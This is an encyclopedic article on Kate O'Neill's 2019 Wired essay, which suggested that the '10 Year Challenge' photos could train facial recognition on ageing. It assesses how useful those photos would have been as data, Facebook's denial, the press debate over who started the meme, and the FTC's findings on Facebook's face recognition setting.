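# Kate O'Neill's 2019 Wired essay on the "10 Year Challenge" and facial recognition data

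## The meme, the tweet and what the essay argued

The 10 Year Challenge was a social media meme of January 2019 in which people posted a photo of themselves from about 2009 beside a current one. On 15 January, while it was still spreading, the American author and technology consultant Kate O'Neill published an essay about it in the magazine Wired. She thought the paired photos, labelled with their years, could be used to teach software how people age, and that people should know this before they joined in. Facebook denied any part in the meme, and the press argued for the next week or so about whether O'Neill had identified a real problem or merely spoiled a harmless game.

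In The Week's *The empowering beauty of the 2009 vs. 2019 photo challenge*, Jeva Lange traced the challenge to the turn of the year and described a sudden jump over about three days, after which it seemed inescapable on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram. Some people used the tag #HowHardDidAgeHitYou, some compared 2008 with 2018, and others paired their first profile picture with their latest. CBS News, in *Is the "10 Year Challenge" on Facebook a privacy scheme*, reported that the social media monitoring firm Talkwalker had counted 5.2 million engagements on Facebook in three days. An engagement is normally a like, a comment or a share, so the figure is a better measure of attention than of the number of photos posted. CBS News said only that "millions" of people had taken part across all the platforms.

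O'Neill had been one of Netflix's first hundred employees, ran a consultancy called KO Insights, and had published the book *Tech Humanist* in 2018. She usually spoke to business leaders, advising them on, among other things, how to respect their customers' data. In *Preparing for the Next 10+ Years*, her follow-up to the episode, she described the reaction as a switch in perspective, because she was now talking to the customers.

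The essay grew out of a tweet O'Neill posted on Saturday 12 January, which she later called "flippant" and "semi-sarcastic". In the tweet, reprinted by the television station WSLS (2019), she wrote that ten years earlier she would probably have played along with the meme, but now she "ponders how all this data could be mined to train facial recognition algorithms". It drew more than 20,000 likes, according to The Journal's *Is there a dark side to the 10-Year Challenge meme?*, and many objections, most commonly that Facebook already had everybody's pictures. She answered in further tweets and then, on Tuesday 15 January, in Wired. Facebook issued its denial the next day. O'Neill appeared on the American radio programme Marketplace on Thursday and on the US public radio network NPR on Sunday 20 January. BBC World News also interviewed her, and The Daily Show mentioned the affair.

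### How software learns from faces

A modern facial recognition system learns from examples rather than from handwritten rules about noses and cheekbones. These examples make up its training set, a large collection of photos, each labeled with what it shows.

In facial recognition, the label is the person's identity. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) describes the usual training procedure. The network turns each photo into a list of numbers, then uses the list to estimate the probability that the photo shows each person in the training set. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right person, so it is about 0.1 if that probability was 90 per cent and about 4.6 if it was 1 per cent. The training procedure then adjusts the network slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across the whole collection. Many current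 methods also require the right person to score higher than the others by a margin. The trained network produces similar lists for photos of the same person and dissimilar lists for photos of different people, even if those people were not in the training set. The list for a face is called the face template. To decide whether two photos show the same person, the system checks whether the similarity between their templates passes a threshold.

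Ageing makes facial recognition harder, as do differences in lighting and pose. Bledsoe, Chan and Bisson, who were working on facial recognition at the time, listed ageing among its difficulties in 1966. Huang, Zhang and Shan (2022) note in *When Age-Invariant Face Recognition Meets Face Age Synthesis* that when the age gap is large, age-related changes can dominate a face's appearance. Recognising people across such gaps is called cross-age recognition, and a system gets better at it by training on photos of the same people at different ages, with each person's photos under the same label.

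Unlike face recognition, age estimation software estimates a person's age from a photo of their face without needing to identify them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face software from any developer who submits it, runs separate programmes for the two. Hanaoka, Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Age Estimation And Verification (AEV) Application Programming Interface (API)*, the specification for the age tests, note that recognition software identifies people by comparing two photos, and that developers build it on different networks and train it towards different goals. A training example for age estimation needs only one photo and the person's age when it was taken. NIST also offers an optional test in which the software receives a second photo of the same person at a known age, on the theory that this could help with people who look young for their age.

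Age progression produces a picture of what a face will probably look like when older. Some early methods modelled the changes in a face mechanically, and Huang and colleagues write that these needed large numbers of paired photos of the same people over long periods. Many newer methods learn from unpaired photos. They identify what faces in one age group have in common and apply it to a face from another.

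A typical post in the 10 Year Challenge indicated that two photos showed the same person and were taken about ten years apart. Cross-age recognition and age progression can use this information directly. Age estimation would also need the person's age, which was not part of the meme's format.

Most of the public debate conflated the three tasks, as did the tweet that started it. O'Neill wrote of training facial recognition on "age progression and age recognition", and the second phrase could mean guessing someone's age or recognising someone who has aged. The confusion is partly understandable, because training a system on one task can help it with another. Huang and colleagues built a single system that recognises people across ages and also draws them older or younger, and they trained it on age estimation as well so that it could separate the facial features that show age from those that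 show identity. The distinction still matters when criticising or defending the photos, because a collection can be good for one task and nearly useless for another.

### The argument

O'Neill's reasoning, as news accounts quoted it from Wired and as she repeated it on the radio, has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Labelled pairs of photos of the same people, a known number of years apart, are useful for training software on how faces age.
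2. Ordinary profile photos are a noisy source of such pairs.
3. The meme led people to produce cleaner ones.
4. Someone could collect them.
5. Therefore the photos could serve as training data, and people should share with that in mind.

She made her first point by asking readers to imagine training an algorithm on age-related characteristics, particularly age progression. They would want "a broad and rigorous data set" with many people in it, according to the long extracts in Local 10's *Facebook's 10-year challenge*, and it would help to know that the photos were a fixed number of years apart. This accurately describes what an engineer would like to have. Three years later, Huang and colleagues still called it infeasible to collect a large paired data set for training a model to age faces convincingly. But researchers had turned to methods that do not need pairs because of this scarcity,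 so paired photos were not indispensable.

Some people objected that Facebook already had the pictures. O'Neill agreed, but wrote that anyone searching profile photos for signs of ageing would find a lot of "useless noise", because people upload old pictures late and out of order, or use a photo of their child, car or dog. On Marketplace's *Could a meme be helping facial recognition software?* (2019), she added that the date in a photo's metadata is often lost when the photo moves between platforms, and that platforms sometimes remove it to protect privacy, which she found ironic.

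People who build face collections worry about much the same problems. *Different Defects, Different Effects* (2026) covers five kinds of defect in such collections, including invalid content, pictures with more than one face, and split identities, where photos of one person appear under two different names. A dog as a profile picture is invalid content. Engineers also tolerate a fair amount of this. Kim and colleagues report that large research collections from the web often get their identity labels from automatic grouping, and that errors remain after cleaning. O'Neill was right that profile photos are messy, but that would not necessarily have stopped anyone from using them.

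O'Neill argued that the meme added human labour. Each participant chose two real photos of themselves, put them side by side and stated the years, often with a caption about where they had been at the time. She called the result a "clean, simple, helpfully labeled set of then-and-now photos". GBH's *Could the 10 Year Challenge Be Putting Your Data at Risk* (2019) wrote up her NPR interview, in which she argued that taking part helped to verify and curate previously unsorted data. This is the strongest part of her case, because it explains how a picture that was already online could become more useful by being posted again. It is also the part most open to factual challenge, since it depends on how many people followed the rules rather than posting a joke.

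On Marketplace, O'Neill told the host, Ryssdal, that the issue was larger than Facebook, and said that data researchers, hackers or any "untoward agent" might collect the photos. The hashtags would have helped them by making the posts searchable. She did not name anyone who was actually gathering the pictures, and her argument did not need her to, because she concluded only that the photos *could* be training data. That conclusion is hard to refute but also rather modest, and she called the scenario "broadly plausible".

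The advice in the last step needs more than plausibility to support it. Almost anything people post online could serve a purpose they did not intend, and nobody can stop to think about all of it. Whether people should have stopped to think about this meme depends on what the software would be used for.

### The uses she foresaw

Her hopeful example was missing children. If a child disappeared years ago, software that can predict an older face might show investigators whom to look for now. She told NPR that facial recognition had already helped police in India identify thousands of missing children within days. That was a success for face matching, and GBH's account does not mention age progression. But researchers are also interested in the harder problem of identifying children years after they disappeared, and Huang and colleagues assembled a test set of child and adult photos of the same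 people for this purpose.

"The majority use is probably going to be for advertising," O'Neill said in CBS News' *Viral '10-Year-Challenge' Could Put Your Cyber Security At Risk*, describing displays that change according to whether the person in front of them is older or younger. Hanaoka and colleagues also list age-tailored advertising among the applications that the NIST tests are meant to support. This use requires age estimation, however, so it is the one for which the meme's photos were least suited.

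The essay's insurance example alarmed people. O'Neill wrote in Wired that someone who seemed to be "aging faster" than their cohorts might look like a bad risk, and might pay more for cover or fail to get it. To assess this, an insurer would compare the age a face suggests with the applicant's real age, which it already has on file. O'Neill presented this as a possibility, and CBS News noted that there was no evidence so far of any insurer doing it.

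Her worry about the police goes back to *Tech Humanist*, and she quoted the passage again in *When Training Data Becomes Targeting Data* (2026). Amazon had begun selling real-time facial recognition to police in Orlando, Florida, and Washington County, Oregon. She wrote that officers could use it to follow suspects, but also protesters and other people they considered a nuisance. This was the best supported of her examples in 2019, because the product existed and had buyers. It also depended least on the 10 Year Challenge, because police can already search for a face with a recent photo, and better cross-age recognition would mainly let them keep using an old one.

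### What she did not claim

O'Neill did not claim that Facebook had started the meme, as she pointed out on Marketplace within two days of the essay. In her follow-up she called it "a thought experiment, not an accusation" and said she did not suspect the company of starting the meme. But the essay gave readers some reason to think she had made that claim. She wrote "Even if this particular meme isn't a case of social engineering" and went straight on to discuss Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The Journal took this as a hint that someone might have designed the trend to gather data. O'Neill also wrote afterwards that Facebook, after so many lapses, was not above suspicion.

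O'Neill did not say that training software on the photos was bad in itself. Fox 32 Chicago's *Is Facebook's '10 Year Challenge' meme a creepy facial recognition gambit?* reported that she raised that question on Twitter and answered "Not necessarily", and in Wired she wrote that such training was in a way inevitable. She allowed on Marketplace that the meme "could be perfectly innocuous". She was concerned about the type of game that gets large numbers of people to give the same specific information about themselves in the same form, and she expected to see more of them.

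## Whether the photos would have made useful training data

O'Neill assumes that face software had trouble with ageing and that pairs of photos taken ten years apart would have helped. The software did have this trouble in 2019, but mostly with photos taken more than ten years apart.

The usual test of face matching at the time was Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 6,000 pairs of news photos, half of which show the same person twice. The best systems scored above 99 per cent. Zheng, Deng and Hu (2017), in *Cross-Age LFW*, argued that these scores were too optimistic, partly because the two photos of the same person were only about five years apart on average. They asked 300 student volunteers to search the web for photos of the same people, adding words such as "young", "old" and "childhood" to the names. The resulting 3,000 same-person pairs had an average gap of 16.6 years. Accuracy on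 the new test was roughly 10 to 17 percentage points lower. VGG-Face dropped from 97.85 to 86.50 per cent, and Noisy Softmax from 99.18 to 82.52.

Ageing may not have caused all of that drop, because Zheng and colleagues also made the different-person pairs harder by matching them for gender and race. In the original test, a crude rule that looks only at gender, race and the size of the age gap gets 86 per cent of the pairs right. On the new pairs, a similar rule gets 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from losing this shortcut.

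In *AgeDB*, Moschoglou, Papaioannou and colleagues isolated the effect of time better by testing three systems on pairs of photos exactly 5, 10, 20 and 30 years apart. Increasing the gap from five years to ten lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points for the best system and about two for the weakest. At thirty years, the losses were 2.4 points and about nine.

Studies of police mugshots support the same conclusion. At Michigan State University, Anil Jain and Lacey Best-Rowden studied photos of 23,600 repeat offenders and found that software could still recognise 99 per cent of the images up to six years later, after which accuracy began to fall, according to MSUToday's *Aging faces could increase security risks* (2017). Deb, Best-Rowden and Jain (2017), in *Face Recognition Performance Under Aging*, repeated the work with newer commercial software. With the threshold set so that the software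 would wrongly accept only one in 10,000 pairs of strangers, they estimated that 99 per cent of people would still match their first mugshot after 10.5 years in a set from Pinellas County, Florida, and after 8.5 years in a set from the Michigan State Police. For an older version of one of the products, the figure on the Florida photos was only 6.5 years.

Casual snapshots are harder to match than mugshots, so these figures somewhat overstate how well the software would do on the meme's photos. Even so, the meme's ten-year gap was near the limit of what good systems could already handle in adults. Better training data might have extended that limit, but pairs taken twenty or thirty years apart would have been more useful.

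### What researchers already had

Academic collections of ageing faces were small, loosely labelled, or both. FG-NET, from 2002, has 1,002 images of 82 people. In *Cross-Age Reference Coding for Age-Invariant Face Recognition and Retrieval*, Chen, Chen and Hsu (2014) introduced the much larger Cross-Age Celebrity Dataset (CACD), which has 163,446 images of 2,000 celebrities. They used search engines to look up each celebrity's name with a year from 2004 to 2013, and estimated the person's age by subtracting the birth year from the search year. But a search for an actor and "2009" can easily return a photo from 1998. Chen and colleagues call their year labels rough and advise against using them for age estimation.

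Moschoglou and colleagues built AgeDB in response to this kind of labelling. They searched Google Images by hand and kept a photo only if they could work out the person's age to the year from its caption, which left 16,488 images of 568 famous people. They think noisy labels spoil both the training and the testing of a system. On their photos, a leading age estimation system was off by 13.1 years on average.

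AgeDB is the best support for O'Neill's point about labels. A post marked "2009" and "2019" contains much the same evidence that the AgeDB team had to find one caption at a time, and it comes from an ordinary person instead of a film star. But it lacks the person's birth year, which is easy to look up for a celebrity and much harder for a stranger.

### The photos Facebook already had

The most common objection was that Facebook didn't need the meme. Search Engine Journal's *Yes, Facebook’s ’10 Year Challenge’ WAS Just a Harmless Meme* argued this at length, using Facebook's own research. *DeepFace* (2014), a paper by the company's researchers, described a recognition system trained on 4.4 million labelled faces of 4,030 Facebook users, with 800 to 1,200 images of each. Users had been tagging their friends in photos for years, so the company already had plenty of labels.

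Search Engine Journal went further and wrote that the 2014 training data had already accounted for ageing because the photos carried time-stamps. This overstates their role. The researchers used the time-stamps to hold back the most recent 5 per cent of each person's photos for testing, so that the test would resemble recognising people as they get older. They did not train the system to draw older faces. But the general point stands, since a company with tagged albums going back many years can find its own pairs of earlier and later photos.

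O'Neill replied that participants had curated and dated their photos, while ordinary uploads often lose their dates. This argument is stronger for outsiders than for Facebook, which at least knows when a photo was uploaded. That may be long after the photo was taken, as with a scanned print, but software can now help estimate the original date. *Photo Dating by Facial Age Aggregation* (2025) describes a method that uses the faces in a photo to estimate the year it was taken. For pictures of younger people, the method clearly outperforms a scene-based comparison method.

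Fortune (2019) also disagreed with the claim that Facebook gained nothing. Anyone who joined after 2009, or who dug out an old print for the challenge, may have given the company a picture it did not have. The number of people who did so is unknown. The photos were mostly redundant for Facebook, but they would have been more useful to a researcher or company without access to its albums.

### Jokes, filters and flattering choices

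The writer at Search Engine Journal also looked at the top 100 photos under one of the meme's hashtags on Facebook. About 70 per cent showed drawings, animals, objects and logos rather than people. The writer admitted that this was "not a scientific test", yet concluded that so much noise would make the photos virtually impossible to train on. The sample probably exaggerates the problem, because the top posts under a hashtag tend to be the popular ones, and jokes tend to be more popular than photos of strangers.

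Dogs and logos are also the easiest kind of noise to remove. Zheng and colleagues ran a face detector over the pictures their volunteers had found and dropped whatever it classed as a non-face. A post that pairs the user with a film star is harder to filter out, because both halves contain a face. A collector could run a face matcher over each pair and discard those that fail, but this would also discard genuine pairs in which the person had changed a great deal, which are the most useful ones. The alternative is to check by eye, as the Cross-Age LFW team did for more than 10,000 images. In doubtful cases they went back to the original web page and, if that did not help, three people voted. Some wrong labels are acceptable, since human labelling of the kind behind DeepFace typically contains about 3 per cent errors.

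Cleaning the data cannot correct for how people chose their pictures. O'Neill herself told Marketplace that the photos might represent "the aspirational you". People who felt they had aged badly had less reason to join in, and those who did join could pick an awkward photo from 2009 and a good one from 2019. Filters also smooth away the wrinkles that an age progression system needs to learn. A system trained on such pairs would probably show people aging too little.

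The fixed dates are another problem, because almost every older photo came from a camera of about 2009 and almost every newer one from a camera of about 2019. A network looking for what changes between the two could mistake sharper images and different haircuts for signs of age. *Child Face Age-Progression via Deep Feature Aging* (Deb, Aggarwal and Jain, 2020) notes that photos of a person at different ages generally differ in quality and pose as well. Mugshots have less of this problem because police take them to uniform standards. However, the Pinellas County set is skewed towards men, who make up 83 per cent of the people in it.

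Such biases matter most to anyone studying ageing itself. Marina Gavrilova, who co-founded a biometrics laboratory at the University of Calgary, thought that vast numbers of photos taken ten years apart could reveal which groups age more visibly. Combined with profile data, they might also show whether a profession or hobby affects ageing, she said in the University of Calgary's *National Post interview by Marina Gavrilova on Facebook's "10 Year Challenge"* (2019). Researchers could draw wrong conclusions about ageing from a biased sample, however large, but a flattering photo can still help train a recognition system.

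### Whether there were enough of them

The NZ Herald reported a different objection from James Vincent of The Verge, who said that training a facial recognition system typically takes a much larger dataset. Whether he was right depends on whether "larger" means more people or more images of each person. The meme offered many people but not many images of each.

Nobody has published a count of the genuine pairs, so these numbers are illustrative. If a collector gathered a million posts and 30 per cent were real pairs, as the hashtag sample would suggest, the collector would have two images each of 300,000 people, or 600,000 images.

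| Collection | People | Images | Images per person | What dates the faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FG-NET | 82 | 1,002 | 12 | Exact ages |
| AgeDB | 568 | 16,488 | 29 | Exact ages, from captions |
| CACD | 2,000 | 163,446 | 82 | Year used in the search |
| Pinellas County mugshots | 18,007 | 147,784 | 8 | Date of each mugshot |
| Facebook's DeepFace set | 4,030 | 4.4 million | about 1,090 | Photo time-stamps |
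| Meme photos (illustrative) | 300,000 | 600,000 | 2 | Year stated by the user |

The hypothetical set has about 74 times as many people as the DeepFace set but less than a seventh of the images. The gap is even larger for pairs of images of the same person. A person with *n* images has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such pairs, so the DeepFace set has about 594,000 per person and 2.4 billion in total. The meme set has one per person, or 300,000 in total. But every pair in the meme set would span a decade, while very few in the DeepFace set can have, because Facebook was only ten years old in 2014.

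Facebook's researchers also measured how the error rate changed with fewer images per person. With the full set, their network named the wrong person for 8.7 per cent of the test photos. With half the images of the same people, the error was 10.9 per cent, and with a tenth of them, still more than a hundred per person, it was 20.7 per cent. Two images per person would be a very poor basis for training a network of this kind from scratch, so Vincent's objection holds on this point.

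That argument is weaker for refining a network that already works. *DeepFace* also describes a version that takes two photos and decides whether they show the same person. To train it, the researchers collected a second set of 100,000 people, with only 30 images of each, and adjusted just the top two layers of the existing network. Exposing.ai's *MegaFace* describes a public training set with even fewer images per person. It has about 4.75 million faces of 672,057 people, or about seven each, drawn from Flickr albums. The meme would have supplied fewer still, but a developer could plausibly have used its photos to make a finished recognition system more tolerant of a ten-year gap.

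Age progression suits the pairs best. Deb and colleagues trained a module that takes the face template from a photo of a child, together with the child's age in that photo and a target age, and predicts the template at the target age. If *x* and *y* are photos of the same person at ages *e* and *t*, ψ is the network that produces templates and *F* is the module, the training procedure reduces the average of

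‖*F*(ψ(*x*), *e*, *t*) − ψ(*y*)‖²

over all the pairs. This is the squared distance between the predicted template and the real one, and one pair per person is enough to calculate it. One of the collections in the study had an average of only 2.7 images for each of its 9,196 children. With photos of child celebrities more than ten years apart, the module raised the share of searches in which a strong recognition system ranked the right person first from 60.7 to 66.1 per cent.

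The formula requires the person's age in each photo, and a post gives only the two years. Facebook could have looked up the birth date on a user's profile, but an outside collector would often have had to guess the age from the face. Age estimation has the same problem, whether it uses these photos or any tagged album. The youngest users' posts would have been the most useful for the formula, since someone aged 20 in 2019 was 10 in the older photo, and recognition systems perform worst on faces that are still growing.

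### The 2016 photos

In January 2026 people began posting photos and videos from 2016 under the slogan "2026 is the new 2016", and experts repeated O'Neill's argument. Nicolas Papernot, a computer engineering professor at the University of Toronto, told the Canadian Press that AI firms usually have to pay people to record what an image shows and when it was taken, but users were now doing this for free (CTV News, 2026). He thought the photos became more valuable when people posted a current one beside them.

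Sarah Saska, who runs the consultancy Feminuity, called such data "super rare" and very expensive to replicate. She said it could help systems match old photos of people to new surveillance footage, or link them to identity documents. None of the experts claimed that anyone had started the trend to collect data, and its origin is unclear.

The new trend probably produced worse face data than the 10 Year Challenge. Many posts were about skinny jeans, a Drake song or Snapchat's dog-face filter, and a 2016 photo on its own doesn't show how its subject has aged. But Papernot's argument was broader than O'Neill's. He was talking about systems that learn how people, places and things change, and a dated picture of a street or a pair of jeans has some value for those systems too.

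### Whether such pairs still matter

Recent research supports Saska on the rarity of good ageing data. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MeInTime*, reviewed five collections, including FG-NET, CACD and AgeDB, and found too few people, too few long age spans and too many unreliable ages. The meme's photos would have helped with the number of people. They would not have helped with the age spans, because the gaps that Song and colleagues consider critical are those of 15 years or more. (Their estimate that most people in AgeDB span less than 15 years is hard to square with the average of 50.3 years that AgeDB's creators give.)

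Age gaps also continue to affect recognition. *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (2025) gives scores for eight recognition models, and every model scores lower at a ten-year gap than at a one-year gap. One model's score drops from 0.49 to 0.32. Researchers still measure the problem with photo collections older than the meme. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (2025), for example, uses Cross-Age LFW and AgeDB's pairs of photos taken thirty years apart.

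However, developers have largely worked around the shortage when generating older or younger faces. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025) write in *AgeBooth* that adapting an image generator to control age often requires "costly paired images across ages", and propose a method that needs only one photo of the person. Song and colleagues restore damaged photos using pictures of the same person at another age. They train their system only to preserve identity, and add age later, while generating the image. To do this, they compare how the generator responds to the prompts "photo of a person" and "photo of a 24-year-old person", and use the difference to adjust the image. In a test on poor-quality pictures of 20 public figures, their system came closer to the intended age than seven others, though it still missed by 7.4 years on average. *DiverAge* (2026) also makes its correction while generating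 the image, to keep the face recognisable as the same person as it ages.

Real pairs of photos are still useful for checking the results. The only direct way to tell whether a predicted face is right is to compare it with a photo of the person at that age, and *Face Time Traveller* (2026) says such comparisons are often unreliable because so few pairs exist. A few thousand carefully checked posts from 2019 could be enough for this purpose, though training requires far more.

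No known dataset was built from the 2019 photos. The five datasets in the *MeInTime* review all predate the meme. Companies seldom disclose what they train on, so some may have used the photos privately, but there is no evidence that any did.

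## Facebook's denial and the press debate over who was behind the meme

On Wednesday 16 January 2019, the day after the essay appeared, Facebook issued a short statement that much of the press then reprinted. As quoted by CBS News, Facebook said that it did not start the trend, which it called a "user-generated meme", and that the meme used photos already on Facebook. The company also said that it gained nothing from the meme "besides reminding us of the questionable fashion trends of 2009", and that users could turn facial recognition on or off at any time.

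Many people took this as a reply to a single question, whether the 10 Year Challenge was a trick. In fact the debate had merged four questions:

- Who started the meme?
- Who could use the photos?
- Who gained from it?
- Did anyone use the photos?

Who started the meme and who used the photos are largely separate questions. Facebook could have trained software on the photos without having had any part in the meme, or it could have started the meme as a publicity stunt and never used the photos. Its reply mainly addressed who started the meme, although O'Neill had written mainly about who could use the photos.

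### Who started it

The earliest known post of this kind was on Twitter, not Facebook. Know Your Meme's *10 Year Challenge* dates it to 8 January 2019, when a user posted selfies from 2009 and 2019 with the tag #TenYearSelfie and got about 330 likes in a month. A version called "How Hard Did Aging Hit You" was circulating on Facebook by 11 January, when the television meteorologist Damon Lane posted one of the earliest examples still available. Thalen's *Meet the dude who started the ‘How Hard Did Aging Hit You?’* traced the trend to one man's Facebook post. The Quint called the source unknown and guessed that Facebook's feature for resurfacing old posts had inspired the meme, in which case the company would have prompted it without planning to.

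These accounts disagree, and early posts may have disappeared. But the early posters they identify are individual users, and nobody has produced evidence that Facebook planted the idea. The company did not address whether its ranking of posts helped the meme spread.

People were suspicious partly because the format suited machine learning so neatly. *Is the Ten Year Challenge a Facebook scam???*, published on Naked Security, the news site of the security company Sophos, offered a good explanation for this. Social media users constantly invent games. Most die almost unnoticed, and the few that catch on can look designed in hindsight. Marketing departments try to make things go viral and almost never succeed. The argument cannot show who posted first, but it removes one reason to assume that someone designed the meme. Putting two photos side by side is also the obvious way to show that someone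 has aged.

A commentary in the NZ Herald argued that Facebook had little motive to orchestrate the challenge. The writer thought the risk to the company's reputation "would be gigantic" if anyone found out, since its privacy policies were already under intense scrutiny and its employees were leaking more than ever, and the extra photos would have been worth little to it. The argument is persuasive about whether Facebook started the meme but less so about whether it used the photos afterwards, which it could have done without orchestrating anything. In 2014, Facebook's researchers had openly described training *DeepFace* on users' photos.

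The television station WKYC ran a fact-check, labelled VERIFY, on whether the challenge was "actually a Facebook initiative" to collect photos for a facial recognition database or to work on ageing algorithms. Its answer was "According to Facebook, no." WKYC was open about its source, but a company's denial is weak evidence about an accusation against it. The fact-checkers also observed that most people shared a hashtag instead of copying a standard message, which fits an informal trend better than a campaign but doesn't rule out a campaign.

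### How "could be used" became "is a plot"

In her tweet, O'Neill wondered how the data "could be mined". She mentioned Facebook and Instagram as places where the meme was spreading, but did not name anyone who might do the mining.

Wired editor Nicholas Thompson promoted O'Neill's essay with a tweet, which The Independent reprinted, asking what you would do if you wanted to train a facial recognition algorithm on ageing. "Maybe start a meme like #10yearchallenge," he suggested. O'Neill had asked readers to imagine somebody who wanted such data, and Thompson changed the emphasis by imagining that person starting a meme to get it. Facebook replied to him on Twitter that the challenge had "started on its own, without our involvement", according to Global News' *Facebook denies that ’10 year challenge’ is a ploy*.

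Other writers attributed the claim of a plot to O'Neill herself. In TechSpot's *The "10 Year Challenge" may be an elaborate data collection plan*, Gayde wrote that she "proposes that it is all an elaborate data collection campaign". In Nylon's *Is The 10-Year Challenge Actually A Scam?*, Calfee wrongly wrote that O'Neill had tweeted that she thought Facebook was encouraging the meme to advance its algorithms. InsideHook's *Facebook’s “10 Year Challenge” Might Not Be All in Fun* asked whether the trend was "harmless fun or a diabolical plot" and then quoted the tweet, in which O'Neill had suggested neither. Global News described her as examining the plausibility of a "conspiracy theory", but also quoted her setting aside the question in the headline by saying that people must become savvier about their data "regardless of the origin or intent behind this meme".

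The more careful accounts stayed close to what O'Neill had written. The Independent noted that the essay did not explicitly say that Facebook had created the meme, "though it suggested that it may have". That is a fair reading, since O'Neill moved quickly from the possibility of social engineering to Cambridge Analytica. When the host of Marketplace raised Facebook's statement with her on the Thursday, she replied that "in no way did I ever mean to suggest" that the company had directly started the meme, and called the whole thing speculative and hypothetical. By then Facebook's denial was itself news, and headlines about it repeated the accusation.

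The exaggeration probably made it easier for Facebook to respond. The company could deny a plot in one sentence, but a proper answer to O'Neill would have required explaining how it used people's photos and who else could collect them. The NZ Herald's commentator, who did not believe in the plot either, complained that Facebook had a habit of "issuing careful denials which leave certain accusations subtly unaddressed".

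The same commentator suggested why so many people found the theory attractive. Social media makes people post things they later regret, and they feel not quite in control, so a conspiracy gives them someone to blame. The commentator cited psychological research that conspiracy theories offer meaning and certainty in a confusing world, though none of it dealt with this meme. The commentary also gives a simpler explanation, that people had stopped giving Facebook the benefit of the doubt after two years of scandals. The Independent reported that many of the irritated replies to the denial brought up the company's earlier data breaches.

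### What Facebook gained

Facebook's claim that the photos were already on its site was true of many of them. In the early version of the meme that Thalen describes, people compared the first and latest photos they had uploaded to Facebook, so the company already had both. But the version that called for a photo from 2009 did not require it to come from Facebook, and WKYC, which otherwise accepted the company's statement, said only that the photos were "mostly" already there.

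In his Fortune column *Challenging Facebook's '#10YearChallenge'*, Robert Hackett (2019) thought the people most likely to post photos Facebook didn't already have were baby boomers who had joined Facebook late and young people who had just joined Instagram. With millions of people taking part, some probably did post such photos, so Facebook's claim that it "gains nothing" is unlikely to be literally true.

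Amy Webb, a professor at New York University's Stern School of Business, told CBS News that the challenge was "a perfect storm for machine learning", because Facebook could use it to train its systems to recognise small changes in users' appearance. CBS News did not report her as saying that the company had done so. Her argument is reasonable, but it applies better to a company that doesn't already have a decade of tagged photo albums.

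Naked Security compared the meme with the number of photos Facebook already received, which it put at 350 million a day by 2012. At that rate, users would have uploaded about 1.05 billion photos in three days. Even if all 5.2 million engagements that Talkwalker counted over three days had been new photos, and far from all were, they would have made up about 0.5 per cent of that total. This weakens Webb's argument but does not refute it, because a small share of photos can still be valuable if they are unusually well labelled.

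Facebook sells advertising, so it profits when people spend more time on the site and share more there. This was its most obvious gain from the challenge, and it didn't depend on facial data. For this reason, Naked Security concluded that Facebook would benefit whether or not it was behind the challenge. In its reply to Thompson, the company called the meme "evidence of the fun people have on Facebook".

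### Whether anyone used the photos

None of the four claims in Facebook's main statement answers this question, but the company addressed it elsewhere. In a line that Naked Security found in CBS's coverage, Facebook said its face recognition systems were not "tracking, studying, or 'aware' of this meme". If that was true, no project at Facebook was using those systems to study the challenge.

Facebook's software may still have analysed the pictures. The company had a feature called Tag Suggestions, which recognised people in photos and suggested their names. The software made a face template for each user from their profile picture and the photos in which friends had tagged them. If someone with the feature turned on posted a then-and-now picture as a profile photo, the software would presumably have analysed it as usual. This differs from the use people feared, which was training software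 on how faces age.

Some commentators made much stronger claims. Paul Brislen told the New Zealand radio station Newstalk ZB that social media platforms were using the challenge to train their algorithms to identify people, according to the NZ Herald. The newspaper gave no evidence for this, and its own commentator doubted it.

Facebook could speak only for itself, and outsiders did want such pictures. *Orthogonal Deep Features Decomposition for Age-Invariant Face Recognition* (2018) describes collecting photos of celebrities at different ages by entering their names into Google and Baidu with phrases such as "past and now" and "from young to old". Facebook's statement would not have reassured someone worried about such collectors. Even if a user turned off Facebook's facial recognition, anyone could still copy their public photos.

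### The on/off switch

Facebook's last claim, that users could turn facial recognition on or off at any time, is the best documented because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later examined it. In a complaint dated 24 July 2019, the FTC accused the company of misrepresenting how the setting worked.

Facebook introduced Tag Suggestions in 2010 with recognition on by default. Users who did not want it had to change a setting from "Friends" to "No One", after which Facebook would delete their template or not make one. In December 2017 the company announced a replacement called Face Recognition, which covered more uses. Quiñonero Candela (2017), in *Managing Your Identity on Facebook With Face Recognition Technology*, presented the new features as optional tools that would, for instance, tell people when someone might be using their picture as a profile photo.

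Facebook moved existing users to the new setting only after showing them a notice three times. According to the FTC, about 30 million American users had not seen it three times and stayed on the old setting. Another 30 million or so who joined after April 2018 also got the old setting. For all these users, facial recognition was on unless they had turned it off. Yet that April, Facebook removed all references to Tag Suggestions from its platform and rewrote its data policy to say that it used facial recognition on people "if you have it turned on".

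The advocacy group Consumer Reports had already complained to the FTC that some users lacked the Face Recognition setting. The FTC's account is somewhat more favorable to Facebook, because the old Tag Suggestions setting also controlled whether the company made and kept a template. Facebook's January statement that users could turn the feature off was therefore narrowly correct. But many users had never turned it on, and those with only the old setting would not have found the control under the name used in the data policy. WKYC's fact-check ended by telling readers to open their settings and click on "facial recognition", which would not have worked for those users.

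Facebook retired the old Tag Suggestions setting on 3 September 2019. Narayanan (2019) wrote in *An Update About Face Recognition on Facebook* that people moving from Tag Suggestions would have recognition off unless they turned it on. People who already had the newer setting received no notice. Facebook had carried over their earlier choice, so some of them would still have had recognition on because of the original default.

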